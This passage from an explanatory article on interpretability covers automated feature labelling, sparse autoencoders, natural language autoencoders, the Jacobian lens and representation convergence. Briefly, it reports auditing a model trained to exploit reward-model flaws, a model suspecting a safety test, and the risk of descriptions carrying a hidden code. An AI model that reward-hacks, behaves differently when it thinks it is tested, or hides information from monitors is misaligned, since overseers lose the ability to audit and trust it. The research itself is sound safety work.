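The first results were poor. According to OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, the vast majority of labels for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had low scores, and GPT-4's labels were worse than ones written by people. About 1,700 neurons (0.6%) had labels that scored 0.8 or more. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 neurons. Simply predicting that a neuron is active throughout the first five texts in its file, which are always the ones that activate it most, would have scored 0.23.

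OpenAI suggested that a neuron may get a low score because it is polysemantic or because it represents a single concept that people have no word for. A poor label for an ordinary concept can also produce a low score, so the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

High scores weren't very reliable either. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model write sentences containing things the label covered, and they searched a large collection of text for other things that activated the neuron. The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

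### Scores for latents

Labels for SAE latents do better, although their scores are on a different scale. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 latents from the language model Gemma-2-2B. They tested each label on 50 texts that activated the latent, at varying strengths, and 50 random texts that did not. Predictions based on the labels about whether a text activated the latent were right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

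High accuracy can overstate how well a label predicts a latent's activity, because most latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of ordinary texts, and a model using its label correctly classifies 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones. Out of 10,000 texts, it will pick out 90 of the 100 active ones and 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only about 8% of its picks will be right. A label like this helps a researcher browse a dictionary, but it is unreliable for predicting when the latent will be active.

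A single score is also a poor guide to which latents are nameable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling and scoring with different random samples of active texts. Lasting differences between latents, rather than the choice of sample, accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in another. The ten latents with the best detection scores in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best in the next.

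Averaging detection scores over several samples would help. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, it would take about 14 samples in the first model and 40 in the second to reach the 75% that van der Ben and colleagues count as good. Without this repetition, any experiment that compares nameable latents with unnamed ones would sort many latents into the wrong group.

Chen found another problem, in the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The code that built the tests marked more tokens in inactive texts (3.6 on average) than in active ones (1.9). A rule that counted the marks and ignored the label was therefore right 96.9% of the time when given the number of marks in the inactive texts. The language models that did the scoring were right 83.8% of the time.

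The language models may not have been counting marks, though. When Chen removed the difference, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but the score of the one original model that could be retested hardly changed. Chen also ran a simulation test on new texts with a commercial model called Jev. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real values when it had the right labels and 0.01 when the labels were shuffled between latents. So the labels do contain information, but a score is hard to interpret without a comparison like this.

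### Coffee and coffins

Automated labels often go wrong by describing only the most common case of what a feature responds to. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested published labels for latents in Meta's Llama 3.1. One latent labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", which also begins the word "coffin". When the prompt described five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally wrote about a coffin, but with the latent suppressed it used words such as "casket". Another latent, labelled as being about Morocco, responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".

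These latents aren't hard to name. "Words containing 'coff'" is as short as the published label and fits better. Contrast examples can find such a label by separating two possible labels that usually go together. Here, "espresso" and "coffin" test whether a latent responds to the meaning of "coffee" or to its spelling. OpenAI had already found in 2023 that labels scored better if GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and then revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

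Labels were also a poor way to tell latents apart. Three latents in different layers of Llama all had the label "references to coffee", but they responded to different parts of the same text. Another five, all in one layer, had different labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but the ten terms the researchers chose to suit each label did not generally activate the matching latent more than the others. The "drinks" latent was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", and inactive on the word "coffee" by itself. In the most extreme case, a latent labelled as being about climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

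The researchers picked these examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it does. Some labels in the same study held up well. For example, a latent labelled as marking "would have" and similar expressions was active on those words, and amplifying it made the model write hypothetical sentences.

### Feature absorption

Sometimes a label describes the feature correctly, but the latent fails to activate on some examples of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". The model could still spell the word, and a linear probe still detected the S.

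The cause is the way SAEs are trained. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as the direction $w_1$ and "short" as a perpendicular direction $w_2$, both of length 1. The activation for "short" is then $w_1 + w_2$. An SAE with one latent for each direction rebuilds this activation with two active latents, each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. But the SAE could learn a latent for "short" that points along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$. This latent rebuilds the same activation alone, with a value of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The penalty is lower, so training favours this solution, which leaves the "starts with S" latent off for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It can happen whenever a narrow feature always occurs with a broader one.

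They confirmed by ablation that the information about the letter S had moved into the "short" latent. On the token "short", removing this latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter. When they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction before removing the latent, the removal no longer had a significant effect.

Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, average rates reached about 35% of the cases that a probe gets right, but the evidence from real language models covers only first letters. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's latent for the letter "a" stopped responding to most words beginning with "ab" once there was an "ab" latent, which looks like another case of absorption.

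Ordinary scoring can easily miss these gaps. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that responds to 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. A test with 20 such tokens would include one exception on average, which would look like noise. To find the exceptions, researchers need a probe for the same concept, so they can look for cases where the probe correctly detects the concept but the latent doesn't activate.

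Researchers cannot build such a probe for an unnamed latent, because they do not know which cases should activate it. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead look for a mismatch between what activates a latent and the direction it adds to the reconstruction, which they could do without knowing what the latents mean. Absorption produced this mismatch in their small artificial example, although it can have other causes.

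### Good labels for random networks

A label can also be right without reflecting anything a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled the latents. In the larger models, these labels scored about as well as those for the trained versions. The gap was wider in small models.

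Even a random network usually turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for which "the word 'Tuesday'" is a correct label. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, the labels' scores fell to about chance.

Latents from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens, while latents in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features. A high label score is therefore evidence that a latent tracks something in the text, but showing that this results from training requires a comparison with a random network.

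Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The labels scored 88%, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. Under this constraint, however, each latent's direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some meaningful direction, whereas two unrelated directions in that model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers instead fixed the weights that largely determine what activates each latent, only about 30% of labels scored above 70%. So learning does affect the scores, though less than people might have assumed.

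*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make such comparisons routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. This check is easy to run on a neural network, since anyone with the weights can randomise them and repeat the analysis. Researchers can also randomise only some of the weights to answer more specific questions, such as whether the information was already in the embeddings.

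### What activates a latent and what it changes

Most automated labels describe only the texts that activate a feature. As OpenAI pointed out, a neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, so the label "full stops" doesn't show which it does.

Huang and colleagues tested whether labelled neurons had the effects their labels suggested. For a neuron labelled "years", they could give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year, and see whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had such effects. The labels may have been wrong, or the model may spread this information over many neurons.

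*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

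They tried two ways of labelling a feature by its effect. One finds the tokens the feature promotes, using the same vocabulary projection that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov used. The other amplifies the feature on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change the most. In both, a language model turns the list into a description.

To test the labels, they amplified the labeled feature and two random ones, then asked a language model which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of latents in Gemma-2, the model chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating texts and 57% with labels based on the vocabulary. Labels based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature. Combining the two kinds of information worked best on both tests, with gains of 6 to 10 percentage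 points for Gemma-2.

It makes sense to keep two labels for each latent, one for what activates it and one for what it changes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's results suggest that anyone steering a model should use the first label only to shortlist latents, then measure each one's effect on the output before choosing.

### Checks before accepting a label

The number of these checks a label needs depends on how it is used. A label for browsing a dictionary of features can be rough, but one used in a safety monitor should pass them all.

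| Check | How to do it | Does it work without a label? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Write new texts that the label covers, including unusual ones, and see whether they activate the feature | No |
| Recall | Sample texts from every level of activity and see whether the label covers them | No |
| Contrast examples | Test texts with the same words but a different meaning, and the reverse | Partly: change active texts one word at a time and note which changes turn the feature off |
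| Missing cases | Compare the feature with a probe for the same concept | No |
| Shuffled labels | Score the feature with another feature's label | No |
| Random network | Repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights | Yes |
| Effect on output | Amplify and remove the feature, and compare the results with those for random directions | Yes, except for judging whether the effect fits the label |
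| Repetition | Repeat the tests with new samples of text | Yes |

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes a way to test whether the texts that activate a latent belong together, without having to describe what they share. In this test, called intruder detection, a person or a language model tries to pick out the one text that doesn't activate the latent from several that do. It resembles the image test that Colin and colleagues gave to people.

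Intruder detection is especially useful for a latent whose labels keep failing. If people can reliably spot the intruder, they can see what the other texts share, and probably nobody has put it into words yet. If they can't, the latent may mix several unrelated things, or it may track something people don't notice. The latent's effect on the output could help tell these two cases apart, since different effects on different groups of texts would suggest a mixture.

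## How much of a network's activity can be put into words?

Even if every latent had an accurate label, part of a network's activity would have no description, because SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly. Their reconstruction errors give one estimate of how much is missing. Two methods from 2026 instead estimate how much can be put into words. One translates whole activations into text, and the other isolates the activity that prepares a model to output particular words. The results differ widely, mainly because the methods measure different things.

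### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE's error is the activation minus its reconstruction, $e = h - \hat h$. Gao and others (2024) found that as SAEs get larger, the error falls towards a fixed level above zero, so small dictionaries can't be its only cause. They suggested that activations have some components with a denser structure than SAE features, such as random noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied these errors in SAEs for two Gemma models and Llama 3.1. They looked for the matrix *B* that best predicts the error from the activation, and split the error into two parts:

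$$e = \underbrace{Bh}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bh)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

The French example shows why an error might be linearly predictable. Suppose the dictionary has latents for recipes and news reports but none for languages. It reconstructs the French recipe at (3, 1) as (2, 2), so the error is (1, −1). For all eight texts, the error is the part of the activation along the language direction, which a matrix can compute exactly. We would therefore expect a large linear error if an SAE lacks some features, even familiar ones.

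In the real SAEs, the best matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear probe usually explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

When Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths with about the same number of active latents, the wider ones had less linear error. In the middle layers, however, nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. Suppose an SAE misses 20% of the variance, and nonlinear error accounts for 10 of those 20 points. A much larger SAE might miss only 12%, but 10 points would still be nonlinear error. In other layers, nonlinear error's share of the variance fell slightly as SAEs grew.

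The nonlinear error also seems to contain fewer features that an SAE could learn. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of an existing SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE for the nonlinear part did modestly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and the labels for its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. The nonlinear error still matters, because adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

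None of these results measure how much of a network's activity is unnameable. The linear error probably includes many ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find. Some of the nonlinear error may come from the SAE itself, since that error depends on the SAE's output. The part that an SAE does reconstruct also includes latents that nobody has managed to label.

### Latents that are active on most tokens

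Dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, are especially hard to label. The usual method compares texts that activate a latent with texts that don't. When nearly every text activates the latent, as with the Llama latent labelled as being about climate change, there are few texts left to compare against.

A dense latent could be a side effect of training, or it could do something useful on every token. For example, a latent might track how far into the text a token is. "Distance from the start" would describe it exactly, but a test that checks only whether the latent is active would score this label poorly, because all the information is in how strongly it activates.

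The work on entropy neurons suggests that a better approach is to study what a dense latent does. Researchers could measure how its value changes with position, sentence boundaries or the model's confidence, then alter it and see how the output changes. Until someone has tried this, a dense latent without a label is weak evidence that the network contains something people can't describe.

### Turning activations into text and back

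A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in sentences, without first dividing it into latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents NLAs built for three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study.

The first part, the verbaliser, is prompted to describe an activation, which replaces one token's embedding in the prompt. It then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second part, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

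A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation from a later layer, because it has never received one as input. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short list of what a language model would be attending to there. They trained the verbaliser to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.

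Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes several descriptions *z* of each activation *h*, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that let the reconstructor *R* recover *h* accurately. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. Both reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right].$$

An additional penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting into unreadable text. In early experiments without a warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

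The standard score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar h\|^2\right]}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

### Why 0.7 doesn't mean 70% of the meaning

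An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructions explain 70% of the variance in the activations, not that words capture 70% of what the model represents. The eight texts in the French example show the difference. Suppose the verbaliser writes only "recipe" or "news report", and the reconstructor returns the average activation for that kind of text.

| Description | FVE |
|---|---|
| Kind of text only | 0.72 |
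| Language only | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.97 |

Naming the kind of text scores 0.72 because the activations vary most along that direction. But in the steering example, the probability that the model continued in French depended only on the language direction, so the description with the higher score would leave out everything that affected the output. Variance measures how much the activations change, and a small change can affect the output more than a large one.

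The missing 30% might still be expressible in words. FVE was still rising with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so longer training would probably have recovered more. Descriptions are also limited by their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token description can carry at most about 8,300 bits, while an activation with 4,096 16-bit entries takes up 65,536. A verbaliser therefore has to leave out a lot of numerical detail, whether or not people could understand it.

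### How accurate are the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus was reading. Claims about the theme of the text were right 64% of the time. Claims that named a person, place or other entity were right only 28% of the time, and claims about specific details 24%. Many false claims were close to the truth. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention.

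Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims reliably. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout reinforcement learning.

These figures cover only claims about the input. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" in the same way, and the verbaliser, itself a language model, could add plausible guesses. Descriptions can also be incomplete. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it thought the scenario was a test, but this did not appear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

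### Editing a description

One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which models tend to complete with "rabbit". In the NLA's description at the end of that line, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered Opus 4.6 along the difference.

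With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Its successes show that the description captured something that affects the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may simply have made that word more likely.

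A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction, although the edit didn't mention any particular answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

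### Finding faulty training data

NLAs have been most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers can then test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer contained the word "vodka", but the word apparently wasn't needed to trigger it. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

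Across five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

A probe for "the user is really a Russian speaker" would probably have worked too, but somebody would have had to think of it first. The NLA's finding was still nameable, since "Russian" is as ordinary a label as "French".

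Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. AI agents had to find the cause of its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing the model's training data. SAEs revealed individual habits but not what connected them. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer also mentioned only the habits, so the choice of layer can determine what the descriptions leave out.

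### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start uses Claude's summaries, which are guesses based on the text, so the NLA may have learned to write similar guesses instead of describing what is in the activation. In 2026, other researchers tested how much the summaries matter, using the published NLA code and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

They first gave each of Claude's summaries an extra sentence stating that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without providing any information about the activation.

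Next, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They trained one NLA on these false summaries and another on normal ones, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in both NLAs' descriptions.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
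| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

More than 99% of the claims made by the NLA that started from false summaries were implausible, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible, even as its FVE rose.

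A small amount of true information may explain part of this. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67.

False claims can also carry information. In the French example, a verbaliser could write "news report" for every recipe and "recipe" for every news report. The reconstructor would learn the reversed meanings and the FVE would still be 0.72, but the text would mislead anyone who read it as English.

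Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that their NLAs don't hide much information in word choice or order. But these tests wouldn't detect a code made of false statements. If the reconstructor had learned that "news report" and "newspaper article" both mean a recipe, replacing one with the other wouldn't lower FVE.

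The test with false summaries shows that FVE can't be used to tell true descriptions from false ones. Even the test's normal NLA, for Qwen, was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, despite having a higher FVE (0.70 against 0.61). The test doesn't show that the Claude descriptions are mostly a code, because it used a small model, a less accurate NLA and a warm start that nobody would choose in practice.

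### Activity that is ready to become words

The Jacobian lens is designed to find a narrower kind of activity, the part of an activation that prepares a model to produce particular words, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer ℓ and token *t*, and the output is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one, *t′*. The researchers averaged over tokens and 1,000 texts:

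$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to output a word from effects specific to one text. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

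About 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the layers where the lens worked well. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few such directions can reconstruct. It never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions could explain.

This small share had a large effect on the model's output. The researchers split the model's representations of concepts into a J-space part and the rest, then swapped one concept for another by changing only one part at a time. In the first test, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the second, they asked it questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider.

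| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer changed to match the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and about 10–15% in the second. As in the French example, a part's share of the variance is a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

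It may still be possible to put the other 90% or more into words, because the lens identifies what the model is ready to say, not everything people could say about the model. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It was therefore using information about the language that lay outside the J-space, and the word "Spanish" describes that information.

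The researchers removed the J-space part from a probe for the past tense, and the probe still responded strongly to past-tense sentences. But the word "past" was far down the lens's list for those sentences. SAE features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and other low-level processing, much of which linguists could name.

The lens also misses some concepts that the model probably could put into words, because each direction stands for a single token. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so it appears only as "black". For Claude Haiku 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues trained a second model to find short phrases instead, and these explained 31% of the variance. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10%, because they calculated it after rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally. The lens also sometimes shows words that the researchers can't make sense of.

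### Measuring the remainder

Pierucci and colleagues treat an NLA's reconstruction quality as a measure of how much information survives translation into language. A better measure would depend on whether the description is true and on what the missing information does to the model. Let *D* be the average change in the model's output probabilities when researchers replace its activations with something else. The score for a set of descriptions would be

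$$S = 1 - \frac{D(\text{reconstructed activations})}{D(\text{average activations})}.$$

*S* is 1 if the descriptions recover everything that affects the output, and 0 if they are no more useful than the average activation. In the French example, the description "recipe" would score 0 despite its FVE of 0.72. Researchers would have to replace the activations at every token in a layer, since later layers might otherwise recover missing information from neighbouring tokens. They would also need to test many tasks, because a rarely used feature may matter a great deal to only a few of them.

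The reconstructor should learn from accurate descriptions and then stay fixed while the verbaliser trains, so that the text doesn't become a private code. Gurnee and colleagues similarly froze the reconstructor in their phrase method. Checkers should also delete false claims before the reconstructor reads the text. Claims about the input are fairly easy to check, but claims about the model's internal state would need separate experiments.

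A low score could still mean that the descriptions were too short. Researchers could test this by training a second NLA with the same length limit but letting it use any sequence of tokens, readable or not. Suppose accurate English scores 0.70 at 500 tokens and the unrestricted code scores 0.95. The gap of 0.25 would represent information that fits into 500 tokens but that the verbaliser couldn't fit into accurate English. It would be an upper estimate of what English can't express at that length, because a better verbaliser might close part of the gap.

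Repeating the comparison at 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens would show whether the gap shrinks as descriptions get longer. If it shrank, most of the remainder would consist of features that need long descriptions. A gap that stayed the same at every length, for several verbalisers, would be much better evidence that the model uses distinctions people have no concepts for.

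## Do more capable models have features that are easier to name?

A score for how well words describe a network's activity applies only to the model researchers tested. Researchers disagree about whether features will become easier or harder to name as models improve. Some think there are natural ways to divide up the world, that people have found many of them, and that better models will find them too. Others think models that surpass people will rely on concepts people lack.

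### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth expects most physical systems to have a short summary that contains nearly everything that matters at a distance. For example, a box of gas contains a vast number of particles, but chaotic motion soon wipes out almost all the information about where each one started. Only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume stay the same, so these are enough to predict how the gas affects things outside the box.

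The hypothesis is that such summaries exist for most systems, that they are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that many kinds of mind or learning system arrive at roughly the same ones. If all three claims are true, a model that understands the world better should have more features that people can name.

One commenter on Wentworth's post separated a "useful" version of the hypothesis from a "unique" one. Short summaries may work well even if there is more than one good set of them. People in different cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, even though their brains are nearly identical. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands while tracking the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to work out what the third island was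 for.

Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but people who have the concept won't each have a slightly different version of it. This would help explain how people can learn a word from a few examples.

The reply is still compatible with unnamed features. Zero now seems natural, but some ancient cultures had no concept of it, and a model could similarly use a natural abstraction before people do. The hypothesis gives a reason to think people could learn such a concept, but they wouldn't already have a name for it.

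### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. And networks tend to learn simple solutions, a tendency that Huh and colleagues expect to get stronger with size.

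They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised case, using pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If snow and mountains each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 4%, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Under ideal conditions, a network trained to tell real pairs from random ones learns activations whose dot products equal the PMI plus a constant. If every scene also has exactly one picture and one description, the rates are the same in pictures and descriptions, so an image network and a text network learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences often contain different information, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

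For evidence, they compared 78 vision models and found that the ones which did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. Their measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each of *n* inputs, it finds the *k* inputs with the most similar activations in network *A* and in network *B*, and averages the share they have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

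Suppose *k* is 2 and the input is a photograph of a dog. If its neighbours are a wolf and a fox in one network and a wolf and a sledge in the other, the overlap is ½.

Better language models also matched vision models more closely on pictures and captions from Wikipedia, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared networks with people on colour. The similarities between colours that networks learned, either from text or from which colours occur together in pictures, roughly matched how people perceive them.

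### Systems that surpass people

Hewitt and colleagues use the term "automatic convergence" for the expectation that the gap will close by itself. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but expect it to widen once machines do things that people can't, as AlphaGo and AlphaFold already do. They also point to adversarial examples and prompts where changing one meaningless word drastically changes a model's answer.

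But greater skill doesn't always require new concepts. A calculator does arithmetic faster than anyone, using concepts that people already understand. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are specialised systems, whereas Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that do well on many tasks. A specialised system may find shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of the world. Both sides could therefore be right if features become easier to name in general models and harder to name in specialised ones. The AlphaZero study, the best evidence that a machine can teach experts something new, also used a specialised system.

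### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Even if all capable models converged on the same features, people might not be able to name them. Pierucci and colleagues treat convergence and nameability as separate questions, since two models trained independently could learn the same distinction that people have no concept for. Wentworth also separates them, making agreement with human concepts a distinct part of the hypothesis.

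In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, two image classifiers could both use patterns that a person looking at the pictures would have missed.

Factors other than the structure of the world can also make models agree. Many models are trained on similar photographs and text, mostly made by people. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, which could push models towards human concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

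### Correcting the similarity scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike just because they are larger. This mainly affects global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in another. With *n* inputs and activations of *d* random numbers, two unrelated networks have an average linear CKA of about *d*/(*n* + *d*). For 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 when *d* is 1,024 and 0.89 when *d* is 8,192. Real activations are less random, but greater width still inflates their scores.

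Deeper networks also have more chances to get a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer network produces 288 scores to choose from.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

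$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85, though the overlap itself is much lower than that. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

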